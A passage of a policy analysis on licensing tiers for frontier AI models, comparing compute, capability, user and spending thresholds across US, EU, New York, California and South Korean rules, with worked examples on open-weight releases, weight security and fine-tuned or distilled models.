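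Current US policy is closest to the last part of this plan. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. On 4 August, officials privately described the testing framework to the companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out American open-weight models, and *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that it leaves out Chinese ones too. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it has thresholds that would lead to action on open models.

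Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the exempt US open-weight models might still face review if their abilities increase sharply. That could work if officials tested the next version before its release. If they waited until a published model showed a dangerous ability, they could warn defenders but could not keep the model from anyone.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. By contrast, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation, according to The Straits Times.

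Most other American proposals concern where an open model comes from. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. These measures may reduce espionage and dependence, but they would do little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can download a dangerous model regardless of where it was made.

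### What a short lag means

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI, and by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to AISI. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" because it is the time a government has between seeing an ability in a closed model and seeing it in an open one.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack on 1 September 2026. If AISI's estimate holds for abilities at that level, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. The estimate may not hold, because a model can match another on common tests and still be worse at the hardest attacks. But an authority without a rule for such a model in December 2026 is taking a risk.

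A short lag between closed and open models strengthens the case for deciding the rules early. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official has 180 days to define a substantial modification, which is longer than the lag Epoch AI reports. A licensing regime could avoid the delay by setting a rule in advance. Once a closed model reached a dangerous level of ability in some field, any developer planning to publish a model's weights would have to test it for the same ability and get approval if it was present.

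The same figures also support the case for lighter rules. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months, refusing one developer a licence delays the danger by only four months, and users will move to the rival. The closed developer's safeguards also protect the public for only a few months. On this view, governments would do more good by spending the money on defences.

The value of a four-month delay depends on the threat. In that time, software companies could use a closed model to find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would later exploit with an open one. The delay is much less useful against a new pathogen, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. A regime might therefore allow a model to be published earlier if it is dangerous only in cybersecurity and defenders have already had access to an equivalent.

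The argument that refusal is futile also depends on the rival being outside the regime. NTIA acknowledged that limits on open weights depend heavily on international agreement. If a treaty covered every developer near the frontier, a refusal would remain effective until a developer outside the treaty caught up.

Policy can also change the lag. The two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, usually by distillation. The committees were arguing for less reliance on Chinese AI, so they had a reason to emphasise copying. To the extent they are right, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting bulk extraction, and an authority could make such detection a condition of their licences.

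### Four designs and a borderline model

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With its refusals removed, the model completes a simulated network attack in 46 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 37% to 56%, which includes the capability threshold of 50%. In the hypothetical three-tier scheme, a hosted version would be in Tier 1.

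| Design | Effect of publishing the weights | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Removes all duties | The developer publishes without notifying the authority |
| Neutral | None | Tier 1: the developer notifies the authority and publishes |
| Stricter | Always raises the model one tier | Tier 2: the developer needs a licence and an outside audit |
| Stricter above a capability threshold | Raises the model one tier if it may be dangerous | Tier 1 on the best estimate, Tier 2 on the upper end of the range |

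Exempting open-weight models creates the worst incentive, because a developer that expected its model to reach the threshold could escape every duty by publishing the weights, which also makes later correction impossible. The EU avoids this by ending its exemption at the systemic-risk threshold.

A neutral rule is simple and gives developers no reason to prefer either form of release. But it does not distinguish between mistakes the authority can correct and mistakes it cannot. If better scaffolding later raised this model's success rate by 40%, to 64%, the authority could withdraw the hosted version but not the published weights.

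Raising every published model by one tier would catch this model, along with many harmless ones. A university group that published a small translation model would have to notify the authority, when it would otherwise have no duties. The burden on each group would be small, but thousands of notices would take staff time away from reviewing dangerous models.

The fourth design is the best of these, provided that the authority sets a separate threshold for publication. About 600 runs would probably show whether a model with a 46% success rate is below 50%, but the authority should not rely on that result if the model will improve after release. If it expects later tools to raise success rates by 40%, it should require approval for models with a success rate of about 36% or higher. The borderline model's whole confidence interval is above that figure, so the authority would assign it to Tier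 2 without more runs.

For an open-weight release, the authority should use the upper end of the estimated range, even where it would use the best estimate for a hosted model. It can correct a mistaken refusal by approving the release six months later, but it can do very little about a mistaken approval once the weights are public.

Tier 2 would still allow the developer to publish the weights. The licence could first require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for a period, recording attempted misuse while outside experts try to break the safeguards. If they find nothing serious, the developer could then publish. The authority would need a deadline for its decision so that a temporary restriction did not become an unofficial ban.

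The Manhattan Institute proposes a more ambitious exchange. Leading developers would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The institute thinks some models can be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, but admits that the range of such models may be narrow. The proposal fits the fourth design well, because the risk evaluations could also decide the tier. But a schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model by a certain date, so the commitment should let the developer publish an older or smaller model if the planned one fails.

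### Weight security as a tier duty

A thief who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model. Theft brings few of the benefits of openness, since the thief will probably keep the weights secret from researchers, competitors and defenders. For closed models, an authority should therefore use the tier to decide how well the developer must guard the weights.

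According to the European Commission, EU rules require developers of models that pose systemic risk to protect those models and their physical infrastructure against theft. The rules do not impose this duty on developers of other models.

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report unauthorised access to its model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident. Only a large developer would need a framework that covers the security of its nonpublic weights. The no-revenue laboratory described earlier would therefore have to report a theft but would have no duty under the bill to plan how to prevent one. A developer's revenue makes no difference to a thief, so weight security should depend on what the model can do.

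A licensing authority can use the same capability test to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights and how well the developer must secure them, because both decisions depend on what hostile users could do with the model without its safeguards. The theft of a model that the authority would let anyone download is mainly a commercial loss. If the authority would refuse publication, the developer should guard the weights against the kinds of attacker most likely to want them, including foreign states.

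In the hypothetical scheme, Tier 1 might require ordinary company security and Tier 2 an outside audit of who can copy the weights. Tier 3 would require the strongest protection before training starts, since a thief could steal a checkpoint partway through the run. One practical measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Copying a 1.6-terabyte model would take three and a half hours at one gigabit per second but about 15 days at ten megabits per second, which would give the developer time to notice the theft.

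Developers that plan to publish a model's weights should have the same security duties as other developers until the authority approves the release. They may see little point in guarding weights they are about to give away, but the tests could still lead to a refusal, which would come too late if the weights had already been stolen. Partners that receive the weights should meet the developer's security standard too, because the weights could be stolen from any of them.

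The duty to keep a closed model under strict security can also end. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears a few months later, that security protects very little, and the developer could ask the authority to relax it. The authority should agree only after comparing the two models in the fields where the closed one is dangerous, since an open model that matches it on general tests may still be much weaker at designing a pathogen.

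## Classifying fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

A developer can get a capable model without a large training run by starting from one that already exists. Maldonado notes that distillation and pruning both give a smaller model much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model or merge several. The four techniques are:

- Fine-tuning: continuing to train an existing model on new data, which changes its weights.
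- Distillation: training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one.
- Pruning: deleting the parameters a model needs least, usually followed by some retraining.
- Merging: combining the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.

When a firm modifies a model that someone else trained, the authority has to decide which compute to count. Counting only the compute used for the modification will put some dangerous models in too low a tier, while counting all the compute behind the model will cover thousands of firms that have adapted a large model for customer service. The authority also has to decide whether the original developer or the modifying firm owes the duties.

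### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when a developer that modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer becomes the modified model's "provider", with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, so the developer counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

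A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the applicable legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

| Original model | Modifier adds | Line for the modifier | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, known | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
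| 10^26 FLOP, unknown to the modifier | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, known | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, known | 4 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Yes, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk |

The modifier in the first row has added only 10% to the compute, so it falls below the one-third threshold however much it has added to the model's abilities. The Commission could still apply the broader test of significant change, because the threshold is only "indicative", but a modifier below it has little reason to raise the question itself.

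In the second row, the same work has the opposite result. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause its customers to be classified as providers. A customer might avoid this by estimating the compute itself, but Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, for example, would put the threshold anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25.

The third row is the most troubling, because the finished model has received 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training and nobody has to notify the Commission. The original developer stayed below 10^25, and the modifier is not a provider. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have counted all of it.

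### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and the firms building on it need new documentation. The modifier will probably also have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission also says the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

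It chose a relative line so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Using the earlier formula for a dense model with P parameters, a modifier that trains the whole model on new tokens crosses the line when:

6 × P × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × P × original tokens

The parameter count P cancels, so the rule compares amounts of training data. The same holds for a sparse model if P counts only its active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on more than about 11 trillion to meet the criterion. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

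The amount of training data is a poor guide to danger, though. Undoing a model's refusals takes only a little training, and a specialist collection of virology papers might come to 10 billion tokens, or 0.03% of V4-Pro's training data. Removing the refusals or training on those papers could matter more to a licensing authority than training on another 11 trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

A much lower threshold would also have drawbacks, because many firms whose changes are harmless would count as providers. Their duties would often be light, since a modifier has to document only its own changes and new data. The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because a modifier that crosses the threshold must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

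The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and plan for them. This is plausible for a hosted model, because the developer can inspect its customers' training data, but much less plausible for a model with published weights.

### Merging, pruning and distillation

When a developer merges models, the guidelines add up the compute used to train all of them. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, although averaging the weights takes almost no computation. The guidelines are less clear about an outsider who merges two published models of this size. The outsider has added 100% to the first model's training compute if the second model's training counts as compute used to modify the first, but almost nothing if it doesn't.

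The guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. This should cover pruning, but the distillation exception described earlier leaves out the teacher's training compute. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants a smaller one. If it prunes the model and retrains it with 10^24 FLOP, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead trains a new student on the large model's outputs with 10^24 FLOP, the total is 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate those outputs. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

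The Commission may be able to avoid this problem when the teacher and student belong to the same developer. It defines a model's lifecycle broadly to include the developer's later work, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that reading, a student distilled from a systemic-risk model would stay in its teacher's class. The argument doesn't cover a developer that distils someone else's model. The one-third rule doesn't either, because that developer has trained a new model rather than modified an existing one.

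### Does fine-tuning make a small firm a frontier developer?

The American laws add original and later compute together. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an existing model. New York's amended law uses the same wording, and the FRONTIER Act's wording is nearly the same. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training could push a model across the threshold even if its pretraining did not.

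Suppose a small firm takes an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $13,000 at the chip price Heim assumes. The modified model is still a frontier model because its total training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A different definition determines whether the firm is a frontier developer.

Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that SB 53 seems to count the base model's compute when a company fine-tunes it. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it under the stricter duties. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily tell whether it did. But Curl also worries about the opposite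 reading, under which companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products near the frontier on open-weight models and not be covered by the law.

His reading of SB 53 overlooks a clause that probably protects the small firm. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The firm in the example has used 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. It is a stretch to claim that the firm also "used" the compute another company put into the model before the firm downloaded it, though one could argue that the threshold refers to a total that includes the original run. New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, has the same clause. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered, which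 is sensible while no court has ruled.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, omits California's clause. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. That quantity could be the compute the entity itself used or all the compute that went into the model. On the second reading, the small firm is a frontier developer, though only in the lowest tier. Adding the clause would resolve the ambiguity.

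However, the clause leaves a gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer, because neither company has used 10^26 FLOP. The third row of the EU table shows the same gap. A licensing regime could close it by assigning the duties to the developer whose training takes a model over the threshold, with a minimum contribution so that nobody crosses by accident. The second company would then be responsible, while the firm that spent $13,000 on a model already above the threshold would not.

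SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, avoided the gap differently, by always making someone responsible. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the fine-tuner was responsible for fine-tuning that cost $10 million or more, and the original developer was responsible for anything cheaper. But a developer that published its weights would have been responsible for changes that strangers made and that it could neither see nor stop.

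Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google but not Airbnb. He suggests that California's Department of Technology make the change, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### New York's lost distillation clause

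Under the New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act, a model made by distilling a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of smaller models that developers make this way. The clause was also aimed at companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly used distillation, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

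The act might not have covered companies that made distilled models, because its duties fell on "large developers", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose distilled models cost $6 million each would have needed to make 17 of them to pass that threshold.

The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause, and the public explanations concern the bill as a whole. Gov. Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill's obligations on large models lacked specificity. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she had opened negotiations with a draft almost identical to California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the result as harmonising with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork of state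 laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the talks, who said the rewrite dropped requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers like DeepSeek, but this is an effect of the change, not a reason for it. The clause was most likely removed because California had nothing like it.

Uniform rules save developers work, but they also give New York the same gap as California. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, as Aguirre's proposal does. This would close the gap but also cover very weak models, because even a tiny student of a 10^27 FLOP teacher would exceed every threshold now in law.

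Distillation is also hard to prove. A developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to, since the web is full of text written by models. The Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of its count partly because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. If a developer's training records indicate heavy distillation from a frontier model, an authority would do better to test the student model and assign its tier based on the results.

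### Rules against splitting a run

A developer might divide its training into parts, or spread it over related companies, so that no part crosses a threshold. The simplest remedy is for the authority to add up all the training that feeds into one model. Cumulative wording like SB 53's already requires this within a single developer, so the developer can't stay below the threshold by relabelling the last part of a run as fine-tuning.

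The American texts are weaker on related companies. They pool affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also pools their AI spending, but the definitions do not expressly pool their compute. New York comes closest, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would let the state treat companies that follow a common training plan as one developer. A licensing regime should expressly treat such companies this way. It should not extend aggregation to an unrelated party who later downloads the weights, since that party and the original developer had no common plan and the rules for modifiers already apply.

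A purpose test covers unforeseen arrangements that fall outside the aggregation rule. The authority asks whether the developer would have organised the training the same way without the threshold. Planning documents would help answer this, as would evidence that the separate parts were useful on their own. Tax authorities use similar tests against artificial transactions. But motives are hard to prove, and a developer can nearly always find a technical reason for dividing its work. The test is also less predictable for honest developers, so it should only supplement a clear aggregation rule.

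A capability test can serve as a backstop, because it measures the finished model however many companies or training runs produced it. Testing a modified model can also take fairly little work, because the authority already has the original's results and can repeat only the tests in fields that the modification might affect, with the model's refusals removed. But the results come only after training. Where a regime requires approval in advance, as in Tier 3 of the invented scheme, the authority has to rely on aggregation and the purpose test to stop a split run before it starts.

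## Combining the criteria into one rule

Every criterion puts some developers in the wrong tier. A compute threshold misses efficient models, a capability test comes too late to stop a training run, and a user count is zero until release. A licensing authority therefore needs several criteria and a rule for choosing a tier when they conflict.

### How the criteria compare

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They sort the possible quantities into four kinds and find a precedent for each in another field.

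- Developer-level properties, such as the number of employees. US workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with 10 or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.
- Cost-level properties, such as the compute needed to train a model. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.
- Model-level properties, such as a score on a cyber test. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured in a laboratory.
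- Impact-level properties, such as the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act uses 45 million a month.

Their default advice is to pick the kind of criterion that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups might use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse might use test results. They then ask when each quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The timing limits which duties a threshold can trigger. For example, a developer that learns only after release that a law covers it can't change how it handled its training data.

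The table applies these three tests to six criteria. Bommasani and colleagues do not rate all of them, so several entries extend their reasoning.

| Criterion | Kind of property | When known | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cost | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Fairly easy, apart from disputes over what counts | Partly, from cloud and chip records |
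| Capability | Model | After training, or at checkpoints | Hard | Yes, if they can run the model |
| Autonomy | Model, plus the operator's settings | After training, though settings can change any day | Hard | Partly, with access to the model and logs |
| Reach | Impact | After release | Moderate for hosted models, very hard for open weights | Partly, from outside estimates |
| Firm size | Developer | Before any training | Easy for revenue, harder for AI spending | Yes, from audited accounts |
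| Weight access | None of the four | When the developer decides to publish | Very easy | Yes, after publication |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of firm size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and a revenue threshold can cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending would mostly exclude such firms, but it could still miss small companies with influential models. Bommasani and colleagues think compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply, and that test results and downstream impact are more promising but still have practical problems.

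### Four ways to combine them

An authority can require all the criteria to be met, accept any one of them, add up points for each, or apply them in sequence. In a sequence, the authority typically uses compute to select which models to test, then assigns the tier based on the test results.

The choice of combining rule affects the error rates even if the measures stay the same. Suppose a regime has three measures, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

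| Rule for the higher tier | Dangerous models included | Harmless models included |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 80% | 20% |
| All three must flag the model | 51% | 1% |
| Any one is enough | 99% | 49% |
| At least two of three, a simple points score | 90% | 10% |

A rule that requires all the conditions makes under-classification more likely, and each added condition increases that risk. It is also the easiest rule to game, because a developer can escape the higher tier by keeping one figure low. A rule that accepts any one condition makes over-classification more likely. It is the hardest to game, because a developer has to stay under every threshold, but the authority has to collect every measurement for every model.

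The points score does best in the table, but mainly because the table assumes that errors are independent. A small, efficient model can have low compute, low spending and few users, so all three measures would misclassify it in the same way. A developer can also lower its score by changing whichever measure is easiest to change. Somebody also has to choose the weights, with very little evidence to go on.

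A sequence is an all-conditions rule, since a model reaches the higher tier only if it passes the filter and then gets a high test score. It differs in that the first threshold can be low, because exceeding it leads to a test and not to the full duties.

Suppose the filter sends 95% of dangerous models and half of the harmless ones on to the same test, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The higher tier would then include 76% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. That is worse than the points score, but the authority would have only about half as many harmless models to test and could spend the savings on better tests. If a better test flagged 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, the higher tier would include 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

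Developers can game a sequence by training just under the filter's threshold or by deliberately doing badly on the test. The sequence is therefore more likely to put them in too low a tier than too high a one, especially if nobody lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### The EU's Annex XIII

The EU combines its threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a list of criteria. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven things for the Commission to consider:

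1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the compute used for training, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
4. the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
5. benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
6. whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market;
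7. the number of registered end users.

The annex gives no weights or order for the criteria and no minimum number that must be met. The presumption about 10,000 registered business users settles only one criterion, so it does not decide the designation.

A points score based on this list would work badly because the first three items largely measure the same thing. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a large model would be given points for its size three times. The Commission can allow for this overlap because it can weigh the items as it likes. The list leaves out firm size and whether the weights are public, but under the list the Commission could still treat a published model's wide use as evidence of reach.

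A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. This helps with the list's main weakness, that nothing happens to a model below the compute threshold until somebody starts a case. The developer of such a model can't calculate its own status, and a busy authority may never review the model. The authority seems more likely to under-classify models through inaction than to over-classify them.

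### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of some large models under Article 32. The enforcement decree sets the conditions, and all three must hold, according to BSA (2026), an association of software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft:

1. The cumulative compute used for training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
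2. The AI uses the most advanced technology.
3. The AI poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Eichen also writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all the criteria. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, joins them with "and". BSA is less consistent, since later in the same submission it treats any AI above the compute threshold as covered, which would make the other two conditions redundant.

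An earlier draft may have been broader. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 package as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". The "or" would have let the ministry cover a dangerous model below the threshold, which the final rule doesn't allow.

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. These duties can also apply to a firm that substantially modifies someone else's AI.

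The second and third conditions have no numerical thresholds, so a developer above the compute threshold still has two ways to argue that it is exempt. For example, it could claim that a year-old model no longer uses the most advanced technology, even if the model is as dangerous as it was on release. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Epoch AI had counted two models above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. Either officials did not accept those estimates, or the other two conditions excluded the models.

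The same decree uses an any-one rule for a lighter duty. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three conditions, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives as follows:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
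- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

OpenAI and Google both qualified in January 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The two rules make sense if the aim is to limit the burden on companies, since an unnecessary representative costs much less than an unnecessary safety programme. But missing a dangerous model also does much more harm than missing a company that should have had a representative, and the all-conditions rule gives little weight to that harm.

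A working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is reviewing the safety rule in Article 32, and BSA expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion. A draft notice would let developers leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities when counting cumulative compute, but it doesn't define that phrase.

### Five developers in the invented scheme

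The three-tier scheme described so far has duties but no complete set of thresholds. The thresholds below are invented, like the scheme itself. The capability measure is a model's success rate on simulated network attacks, and autonomy is left out to keep the example short.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Success on simulated attacks | 20% | 50% | 80% |
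| Monthly users | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Yearly AI spending | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

A developer reaches a level by meeting or exceeding its figure. These are the five developers to sort:

| Developer | Compute | Attack success | Monthly users | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 10^27, planned | 85%, previous model | 200 million | $20 billion |
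| Laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 | 60% | 0 | $2 billion |
| Small cyber developer | 5 × 10^24 | 65% | 20,000 | $30 million |
| Maker of a popular weak model | 3 × 10^24 | 5% | 120 million | $400 million |
| Open-weight developer | 9 × 10^24 | 45% | None recorded | $300 million |

The four rules work as follows:

- All conditions: the tier is the lowest level that the developer reaches on any measure.
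- Any condition: the tier is the highest level.
- Points: the levels are added together. Three points put a developer in Tier 1, six in Tier 2 and nine in Tier 3.
- Sequence: 10^25 FLOP puts a developer in Tier 1 and leads to a test. A score of 50% then means Tier 2 and 80% means Tier 3. A planned run of 10^27 FLOP is in Tier 3 from the start, because there is no model to test yet.

The last column changes the sequence by lowering the filter for Tier 1 and testing to 10^24 FLOP. It also lowers the Tier 2 score to 36% for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights, because users may improve the model later.

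| Developer | All | Any | Points | Sequence | Modified sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 (12) | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Laboratory without revenue | None | Tier 2 | Tier 2 (6) | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Small cyber developer | None | Tier 2 | None (2) | None | Tier 2 |
| Maker of a popular weak model | None | Tier 3 | Tier 1 (4) | None | Tier 1 |
| Open-weight developer | None | Tier 1 | None (2) | None | Tier 2 |

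The rules give the same result only for the large laboratory, and only while it has customers. If it stopped serving the public, the all-conditions rule would move it from Tier 3 to no tier. The laboratory without revenue falls outside the tiers for the same reason. An all-conditions rule that includes a user requirement can therefore never require a new developer to get approval for its first training run.

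The any-condition rule catches everyone, but it puts the maker of the popular weak model in Tier 3, so that developer would need approval before every training run just because its product has many users. This mistake would be limited if user count alone could not place a developer above Tier 2. The rule places the small cyber developer correctly only if somebody has tested its model. Without a filter to select which models to test, the authority would have to test every model in the country to find that developer.

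The points score ranks the popular weak model above the one that can carry out most of the simulated attacks. Tripling the weight of capability would raise the small cyber developer to six points and Tier 2. But it would also raise the laboratory without revenue to ten points and Tier 3, although its model does slightly worse on the test than the small developer's. With the original weights, that laboratory could drop to Tier 1 by cutting its yearly spending to just under $1 billion, without changing the model.

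The plain sequence misses the small cyber developer and the open-weight developer because both trained below 10^25 FLOP. The modified sequence catches both and gives the best results of the five columns, but it requires more tests. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would add many smaller models to the dozens that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25. The authority could start each model on a short, cheap test and save the full assessment for models that do well on it. The maker of the popular weak model would then have to notify the authority and take one short test, a small burden for a company that spends $400 million a year on AI.

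### Predictability and accuracy

A rule based only on compute would be the most predictable, because each of the five developers could work out its tier before buying any chips. With the thresholds above, the large laboratory would be in Tier 3 and the laboratory without revenue in Tier 2, but the small cyber developer and the open-weight developer would have no duties. The rule would therefore miss two of the four developers in this example whose models are a reason for concern. Anyone who wanted to avoid a licence would also know exactly how large a model to train.

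Officials who could weigh everything, as the Commission can under Annex XIII, might place all five correctly. But the small cyber developer would not learn it needed a licence until it had spent its money. A cautious firm in its position might follow rules that don't apply to it, and a bolder one might assume it was exempt. Officials would also find it harder to show they had treated two similar firms alike.

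The modified sequence limits the uncertainty to one step. A developer planning a run knows whether the run's size will require approval and whether the finished model will be tested, but not what the test result will be. The authority can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the pass marks and the kinds of task in the test, while keeping the tasks themselves secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

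The sequence would still miss a dangerous model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, such as a small student distilled from a much stronger teacher. Giving the licensing authority the power to designate individual models would cover that case. If the authority had to give its reasons and could designate a model only on evidence of dangerous capability, most small developers could safely leave this power out of their plans.

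## Self-classification or assignment by the authority

A developer can declare its own licensing tier, the authority can assign one, or an independent verifier can certify it. The developer initially holds most of the relevant facts, so these arrangements differ mainly in how others obtain those facts and who has a reason to distort them.

### Three arrangements

| | Developer declares | Authority assigns | Verifier certifies |
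|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | The developer already has it | The authority must request it or run its own tests | The verifier sees the developer's records and may test the model |
| Who pays | The developer, mostly in staff time | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the developer |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Weeks, if enough verifiers exist |
| Main way it fails | The developer stays silent or reads the rule in its own favour | The authority never hears of the model, falls behind or plays favourites | The verifier goes easy on a client it wants to keep |

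Declaration works best for quantities the developer can calculate, such as compute. It is quick, costs the authority little and produces a figure that officials can check against chip and billing records. It works less well for dangerous capabilities, because the developer decides how hard to look for them. It works worst when a developer declares nothing, since the authority may not know that the model exists.

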